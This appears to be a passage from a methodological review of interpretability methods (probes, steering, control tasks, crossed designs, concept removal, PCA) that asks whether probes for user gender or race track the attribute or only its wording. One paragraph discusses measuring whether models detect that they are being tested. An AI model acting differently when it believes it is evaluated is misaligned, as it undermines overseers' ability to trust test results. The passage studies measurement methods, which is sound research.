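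A steering vector can even produce the right answers by pushing the model towards a particular word, without repairing its reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction", even when told that Alice was married to Bob and asked whether Alice was married to Alice. Steering raised its accuracy on such cases to 100%. When they applied the same vector to problems the model had solved 99.6% of the time without steering, accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" there too.

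Some demographic steering results have a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues reversed the signals of neurons linked to a wrongly predicted race and found that the models often switched to the correct one. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had mostly misclassified White patients as Asian, the mildest setting corrected every targeted error. But the model had only three races to choose from, and the neurons, which were in the last four layers, promoted words such as "Asian". Suppressing that answer could have corrected the error without changing what the model had inferred about the patient.

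*Reading Between the Prompts* also reports problems with steering. Steering towards the group that a user had stated was effective, but as the researchers increased its strength, the answers eventually consisted only of the group's name. Steering towards "no information" did not remove the stereotypes, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. If the probe's classes matched settings that the model used to represent the user, steering towards "no information" should have made the answers more neutral.

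Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary probes pick up patterns along directions that have little influence on later computation. Restricting a probe to the 128 most influential directions greatly improved steering while largely preserving its ability to detect concepts. A probe might therefore steer poorly because it includes many directions with little influence, even if the model uses the attribute. Alternatively, the model may store the attribute without using it, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) also raises.

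*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle. To claim that the model represents a concept, researchers need further evidence that the vector works across different kinds of text, affects that concept specifically and plays a consistent role in the model's own computation.

An experiment can start with a natural cue and then cancel its effect on the probe. In one example from *What gives you away*, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the gender probe gave "male" a probability of 0.88. Adding an emoji changed this to 0.90 for "female", and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activation back towards "male", the extra reassurance disappeared.

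The example is far from typical. The emoji moved the log-odds by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average for emoji. Steering also overshot, raising the probability of "male" to 0.998, or log-odds of 6.2, when the original message had log-odds of only 2.0. The answer may have changed because the activation was now much further on the male side than it had been before the emoji. An exact reversal would add

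$$\frac{s_0-s_1}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

to the activation, where $s_0$ is the probe's output for the original message and $s_1$ its output after the edit. This restores the original output exactly. If the answer still returned to its earlier form over many messages, while reversals along unrelated directions had no such effect, we would know that the emoji acts through the probe's direction. That direction might still represent a feminine style of writing instead of the user's gender.

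## Tests that separate an attribute from its wording

Since steering cannot separate a user's gender from a feminine style of writing, researchers need other tests. These change the probe's labels, its inputs or the texts it classifies. Each can rule out some of the ways wording might produce a good score, but none can rule out all of them.

### Random labels

A control task keeps the texts and the possible answers but makes the labels random. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed the idea for probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy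 on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real tags equally well, but the one with the large hidden layer can also memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

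Other researchers have criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorise words and ignore context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. One explanation is that activations contain each word's identity, which is all a control task requires, so a high control score does not come from the probe alone.

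A bigger problem for demographic probes is that a surface cue can pass the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. In the wedding example, a probe that only detects "husband" scores 85% on the real labels. If each writer had a random gender label instead, no probe could predict the labels of new texts, and the score would be 50%. Selectivity would be 35 points, even though the activations contain nothing about the writer except the word. Description-length probing, the subject of *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), has the same weakness. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, which penalises memorising thousands of words, but a rule about one word takes few bits to transmit.

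A better control keeps the suspected cue and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

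The same method would work for "husband". A researcher would shuffle the gender labels among the texts that contain the word and, separately, among those that do not. In the wedding example, eight of the nine texts with "husband" would still have the label "woman", as would two of the eleven without it. A probe that detects only the word would score 85% on the shuffled labels too, so its selectivity would fall from 35 points to zero. But this control covers only the cues the researcher has thought of.

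### What the activations add to the words

Garg's wording baseline covers many cues at once, but subtracting it from the probe's score can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose that half of a set of texts contain a word that reveals the writer's gender, and that the activations contain an estimate of gender only for the other half, where the estimate is right 80% of the time. A wording classifier gets all of the first half right and performs at chance on the second, so its accuracy is 75%. A probe on the activations performs at chance on the first half and scores 80% on the second, so its accuracy is 65%. Subtracting the baseline gives −10 points, but a classifier using both the words and the activations would score 90%.

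Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed, measures this gain. It trains one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the activation $\phi$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

In the example, the result is $90-75=15$ points. The activations lose nothing for lacking information that the words already supply.

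Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's input layer, which has one fixed vector per word, as the baseline for predicting parts of speech. When they subtracted the baseline's result from each layer's, the first layer above the input contributed 0.20 bits of usable information and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the gap between the two layers. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they mainly lose what the input layer already contained, while information drawn from context lasts much longer.

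The method would be useful for the probes of Chen, Wu and colleagues, whose scores are close to the wording baseline or below it. A probe that scores 0.93 against a baseline of 0.97 could still be right on some conversations that the baseline gets wrong. But there are few such conversations. For gender, a baseline of 0.92 on 480 conversations leaves only about 38 errors that even a perfect combined probe could correct.

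How to interpret a gain also depends on the baseline. If "hubby" occurs once in the training texts, a word-count classifier learns little about it, but a language model may represent it much like "husband". The activations would then improve the prediction because they encode the meaning of a rare word, even if the model inferred nothing about the writer. A baseline of single words also leaves out word order, so the gain could come from a token pair such as "I'm" and "woman".

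### Texts with misleading cues

Texts whose wording points to the wrong answer provide a more direct test. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built a set of such texts for probes that predict what a user's request requires. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information (source), whether it needs calculation or comparison (transformation), and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking (world effect). They trained linear probes for four models on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

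The deceptive set contains 220 requests, each with a misleading cue for one label. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing GPT-5's labels and checked that each was clear and contained a recognisable misleading cue.

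The table shows accuracy on the deceptive requests. Each of the first three rows covers the requests that target one label, and the last row shows accuracy when all three labels must be right. E5 is a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector intended to capture its meaning.

| Requests | Words and word pairs | Words and characters | E5 | Llama 3.1 8B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading about source (77) | 61.0 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
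| Misleading about transformation (70) | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Misleading about world effect (73) | 79.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 97.3 |
| All requests, all three labels right (220) | 38.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 60.5 |

Across the four models, the probes got all three labels right on 58.2% to 62.3% of the 220 deceptive requests, versus 35.9% to 38.6% for the text-only baselines. The standard error of each score is about three points. The probes beat the best baseline by 20 to 24 points on these requests, compared with 7 to 9 points on ordinary ones. The probes must have used something that these baselines could not learn from the same training texts.

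Wording still strongly affected the probes. The Llama probe's accuracy on all three labels fell from 94.0% on ordinary requests to 60.5%. On requests with misleading cues about transformation, it was right two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The test may also favour the probes, because a language model chose cues that are easy to recognise in the text, and these are the cues that word-based classifiers depend on. A probe that relied on a less visible pattern in GPT-5's writing could do well on this set. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

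A deceptive set for gender would contain examples such as women who mention their wives and men who use many emoji. Neplenbroek and colleagues used similar conversations, which paired a stated attribute with another group's stereotypes, and the probes often predicted the group that matched the stereotypes.

### Whether similar sentences explain a probe's transfer

A probe's success on new kinds of text is good evidence only if those texts don't share cues with the training texts. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, measured how much this overlap affects probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They tested 25 models, using the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the probe's direction. To reduce the influence of particular words, they also subtracted each token's average activation before fitting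 the probe.

The main experiment used 40 sets of sentence pairs, each based on one kind of error, such as "These dogs likes to jump" in place of "These dogs like to jump". Li and Kim fitted a probe to each set and tested it on every set, for 1,600 combinations per model. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. At the last token of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 7.8% in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 94.4% in Llama 3.1 8B.

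As a control, they also fitted probes just before the error. In the example, the sentence is still grammatical at "dogs", so a probe that succeeded there would have to use some other difference between the groups. The probes found no signal before the error, but found one in all 25 models at the error and at the end of the sentence.

Li and Kim then compared each pair of sets on sentence length, shared words and the similarity of their activations. Probes transferred more accurately between sets that were more alike on these measures. Each measure had a significant effect in a regression that included all three, but accuracy was still well above that with shuffled labels after the measures' contributions were removed. The strength of this result depends on how the regression scaled the measures. If each was centred on its average, removing their contributions leaves a figure close to the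 ordinary average accuracy, which would have been high anyway. Two sets can also share a cue that none of the three measures captures.

Language models usually assign higher probability to grammatical sentences, so a probe could detect probability instead of grammar. In another experiment, Li and Kim reversed this pattern by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. They then tested the probes on other sets without the reversal. A probe that depended on probability should have failed, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 percentage points.

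In the wedding example, a probe trained on texts with the pattern reversed, so that mostly men mention husbands, would learn to predict "man" from the word "husband". Its accuracy on the original texts would be 15%. If a real gender probe kept most of its accuracy after such training, that would be strong evidence that it does not depend on the word.

The grammar probes did respond to some related properties. They succeeded in 11.2% of cases when tested on contrasts such as plausible versus implausible events, compared with 55.9% across kinds of grammatical error. Together with the results on deceptive requests, this is good evidence that some probes detect more than wording. But grammar and the needs of a request are properties of the text itself, and researchers can edit a sentence to change them. A writer's gender is a fact about someone outside the text, so a message can contain only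 cues to it.

### A crossed design

A crossed design combines every value of the attribute with every value of the cue. For gender and the spouse word, it needs messages from men who mention a husband, men who mention a wife, women who mention a husband, and women who mention a wife. The table shows invented examples of the log-odds a gender probe might give for "male".

| User | Mentions a husband | Mentions a wife | Average |
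|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The user's gender has an effect of $4.5-0=4.5$, the difference between the row averages. The spouse word has an effect of $3-1.5=1.5$, the difference between the column averages, with "husband" pushing the probe towards "male". The probe therefore depends three times as much on the user's gender as on the word. It still gives a woman who mentions her husband a 73% probability of being male, because the average over all four cells is 2.25 rather than zero.

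The spouse word also has a larger effect for women than for men. Replacing "wife" with "husband" raises the log-odds by 2 when the user is a woman and by 1 when the user is a man, so 1.5 is the average of the two.

In ordinary data, most men who mention a spouse mention a wife, and most women mention a husband. If a dataset contained only these two groups, a researcher would see an average of 4 for men and 1 for women, a difference of 3. Let $G$ be the effect of being a man rather than a woman, and $S$ the effect of "husband" rather than "wife". If the two effects add up, the data show only that

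$$G-S=3$$

The true values, $G=4.5$ and $S=1.5$, satisfy this equation, but other values do too. $G=3$ and $S=0$ describe a probe that does not respond to the spouse word. $G=0$ and $S=-3$ describe a probe that responds only to the spouse word, treating "wife" as a sign of a man. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 3 more precise but would not show which of these probes produced it.

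A few exceptions make it possible in principle to separate the effect of gender from that of the spouse word, but the estimates are imprecise. Suppose that men and women are equally common and that 95% of each group mention a spouse of the other gender. The correlation between gender and spouse word then has a magnitude of 0.9, and the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.3$ times what it would be in a balanced design with the same number of messages. At 99%, the variance is about 25 times that of the balanced design.

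Crossing the two factors does not separate the user's gender from the words that reveal it. If every man writes "I'm a man", the effect of 4.5 could come from that phrase. The messages should therefore reveal gender in several ways, such as a family role, a name and an indirect description, and mention the spouse in several ways too. *What gives you away* reports that "My husband and I" and "I have a husband" moved the same probe in opposite directions, so one phrase per cell would not be enough.

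*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) uses a crossed design to show how much the choice of phrase can matter. It examines directions that are supposed to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute these directions as a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, combined them in all 36 ways around the same tasks, and computed a direction for each combination in ten models.

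Two directions from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. All framings shared 27% of the variance in the directions, and nearly all the rest was specific to a particular wording. In four Qwen models, the correlation between model size and how well the direction detected test prompts ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the framing. A researcher who used a single framing could therefore have concluded either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware of them.

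Noël also adapted the control task to directions computed without training. Randomly flipping the sign of each contrast pair's difference destroys the meaning of a published direction but keeps the rest of the procedure. The resulting directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published values. Each score came from the layer that separated the prompts best, so even a meaningless direction could score well by chance. A classifier that used only the words separated the test set almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. Noël limits the claim to the method of measurement, and these results don't show that models fail to notice tests.

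### Removing the direction of a cue

Instead of writing new texts, a researcher could try to delete the cue from the activations. This requires a second probe, trained to detect the word "husband". If its weights are a vector $w$ of length one, each activation becomes

$$x'=x-(w^\top x)\,w$$

The researcher then checks whether the gender probe still works. Iterative null-space projection repeats the procedure with a new word probe each time, until linear probes can no longer detect the word.

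A test that relies on a word probe only makes sense if the probe uses nothing but the word. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a probe can use correlated features even when the target has its own separate dimensions and these alone allow perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes trained for the largest margin, which means keeping the nearest examples as far from the decision boundary as possible. Such a probe will also use another feature if that feature predicts the label for the examples closest to the boundary.

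A hypothetical model represents each text with two numbers. The first is positive when the text contains the word "husband". The second is the model's estimate of the writer's gender, which is positive for women.

| Text | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, mentions a husband | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, doesn't mention one | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, mentions a husband | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
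| Woman, doesn't mention one | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone identifies the word in every text, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally, $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, has the largest possible margin, about 1.41, so training selects it. Removing this direction erases the gender estimate from the first two texts, which are the typical ones, but leaves "husband" perfectly readable in the other two. A second round would remove the only remaining direction and reduce every text to (0, 0).

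Removal can therefore damage the attribute while leaving the cue in place. If the gender probe then failed, the researcher might wrongly conclude that it had depended on the word.

The result depends on the positions of the examples. If the first number were 1 or −1 in all four texts, the extra weight on gender would bring the mismatched texts closer to the boundary, and the best probe would use the word alone. Crossed training data therefore help, but the cue must also be about equally strong in each combination.

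Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested removal on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, repeated removal reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. In two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early could leave a classifier more dependent on the unwanted concept than it had been before the removal. In one synthetic case, this had already happened by the time accuracy began to drop.

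These failures also affect Elazar and colleagues' method, which tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept and measuring the change in performance. Performance fell here even though the classifiers did not use the concept. If a probe still works after removal, the result is equally ambiguous, because the probe may be using a correlated cue that remains.

As an alternative, Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a score based on the texts in which the usual correlation breaks:

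$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy on these texts}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on these texts}}\right|$$

A clean classifier is one that does not use the cue. A researcher can approximate it by training only on texts where the cue has the same value, such as texts that never mention a husband. The invented gender probe was right on 1.6% of conflicting texts and the model's own estimate was right on 76%, which would give the probe a score of about 0.98. A score of zero would mean that the probe does as well on these texts as a clean classifier. The score requires enough conflicting texts to measure accuracy, so it works best with a deceptive or crossed test set.

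A direction that classifies well can also be poor at changing what the model does. In an Alignment Forum post, Fabien, of the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, tested gender directions in GPT-J by activation patching. The test takes a sentence such as "but his favorite color is", replaces the part of its activation along the direction with that from the "her" version, and measures how far the output moves towards the "her" version's output. Directions from ordinary probes performed poorly. RLACE, a method that searches for the direction whose removal most hinders linear classifiers, did better and generalised to harder sentences and partly to French.

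Fabien notes that patching does not check whether a direction encodes only the intended concept. In these sentences, a direction that encodes the pronoun itself might pass the patching test. The French results are evidence against that explanation, but according to a later note in the post, removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

### Agreement between different cues

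If a probe tracks an attribute, different signs of that attribute should move its output in the same direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes passed a version of this test that used names and family roles. The largest comparison of cues, however, measures models' answers instead of their activations.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for advice about health, salaries and the law. Their paper, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, was titled *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* in January 2026. The demographic cues were names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements. Race and gender should not have affected the correct answers.

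For each prompt, they measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with using no cue. They then correlated these changes across prompts between cues that signalled the same race.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
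| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

Replacing one list of names with another barely changed the results, but replacing names with dialect changed them substantially. A study that tested only several lists of names could therefore look robust without showing much about race in general.

The choice of cue also changed which group seemed to receive better treatment. The tests covered three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, for race and again for gender, at least two cues gave statistically reliable differences in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue with the direction shown by most cues in the same combination. Individual cues disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These are not error rates, because the majority may be wrong.

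One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal the group to the model. When asked directly, Llama inferred that the user was Black in 99.4% of prompts with an explicit statement, but in only 14.5% of prompts in African American Vernacular English and under 2% of prompts with an earlier conversation by a Black user. Cues also change other properties of the prompt, such as reading difficulty, which a regression linked with the answers in all nine combinations.

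OLMo2 never identified users as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in those of the other models. It may have responded directly to the wording, but its answer when asked about a user's race may not reflect what its activations contain.

The same comparison would be easy to run on a probe, but the result would need careful interpretation. A race probe that responds to names but not to dialect might depend on names, or it might accurately reflect a model that infers little about race from dialect. Similar responses to two cues would also be ambiguous if both cues have a female meaning, as "mother" and "Molly" do, so cues with less in common make a better test.

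### Refitting principal components

Similar checks can show whether a token pair is responsible for a principal component. The researcher changes how the pair is distributed across the texts, runs PCA again and compares the result with the original component. The table shows the expected results for the earlier example with a correlated pair, leaving out the noise. The concept shifts the activation by 2 along $u$ in half the texts, and the pair shifts it by 4 along $v$ in a fifth of those texts.

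| Data | Variance along $u$ | Variance along $v$ | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 1.00 | 1.44 | $0.51u+0.86v$ |
| Without the texts that contain the pair | 0.99 | 0 | $u$ |
| Pair in 10% of texts, with or without the concept | 1.00 | 1.44 | $v$ |
| Pair's average effect subtracted | 0.89 | 0 | $u$ |

Deleting the affected texts leaves the concept as the first component, as before. Balancing the pair separates it from the concept but does not make it less prominent. The pair still has more variance than the concept, so it alone forms the first component, and the concept moves to the second. The new first component has a cosine of 0.86 with the old one, so a researcher who expected balancing to remove the pair from the first component might wrongly conclude that the pair had never mattered.

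The last row is similar to conditional probing. The researcher computes the average activation for texts with the pair and for texts without it, subtracts the matching average from each text's activation, and runs PCA on the result. This keeps all the texts and 89% of the concept's variance. If the pair occurred in every text with the concept and in no others, the subtraction would remove both the pair and the concept. Deleting the texts with the pair would also remove the concept, so the researcher would have to write new texts that contain only one of the two.

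Deleting the words rather than the texts keeps the sample intact, but it may leave sentences ungrammatical, which can change the activations in other ways. Replacing the words with a neutral phrase is usually safer. Either way, the researcher needs to know how much the component would change by chance. Repeatedly deleting the same number of randomly chosen texts gives a range for comparison.

This matters most when the first two eigenvalues are close, because a small change in the data can then swap the two components or rotate them within their shared plane. Comparing the plane before and after the edit shows whether this has happened. If the plane stays the same but the first component changes direction, the pair has changed the order or mixture of the leading components without adding a direction of its own.

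Regression can also test the name of a component. Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much of the variance in the leading components can be explained by a linear function of known factors. In the example, the pair alone accounts for about 86% of the variance in the first component's scores, and the concept alone for 43%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two are correlated. Adding the concept to a regression on the pair raises the explained share by only 14 points, while adding the pair to a regression on the concept raises it by 57. A researcher who checked only the concept would find a correlation of 0.66 and might consider the name confirmed.

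Kutluozen and colleagues developed the measure on simulations and vision models, where they knew all the factors in advance. In text, the regression can compare only explanations that someone has proposed. The measure is also linear, so a concept arranged in a circle, like the days of the week, would score low even if the model represented it faithfully.
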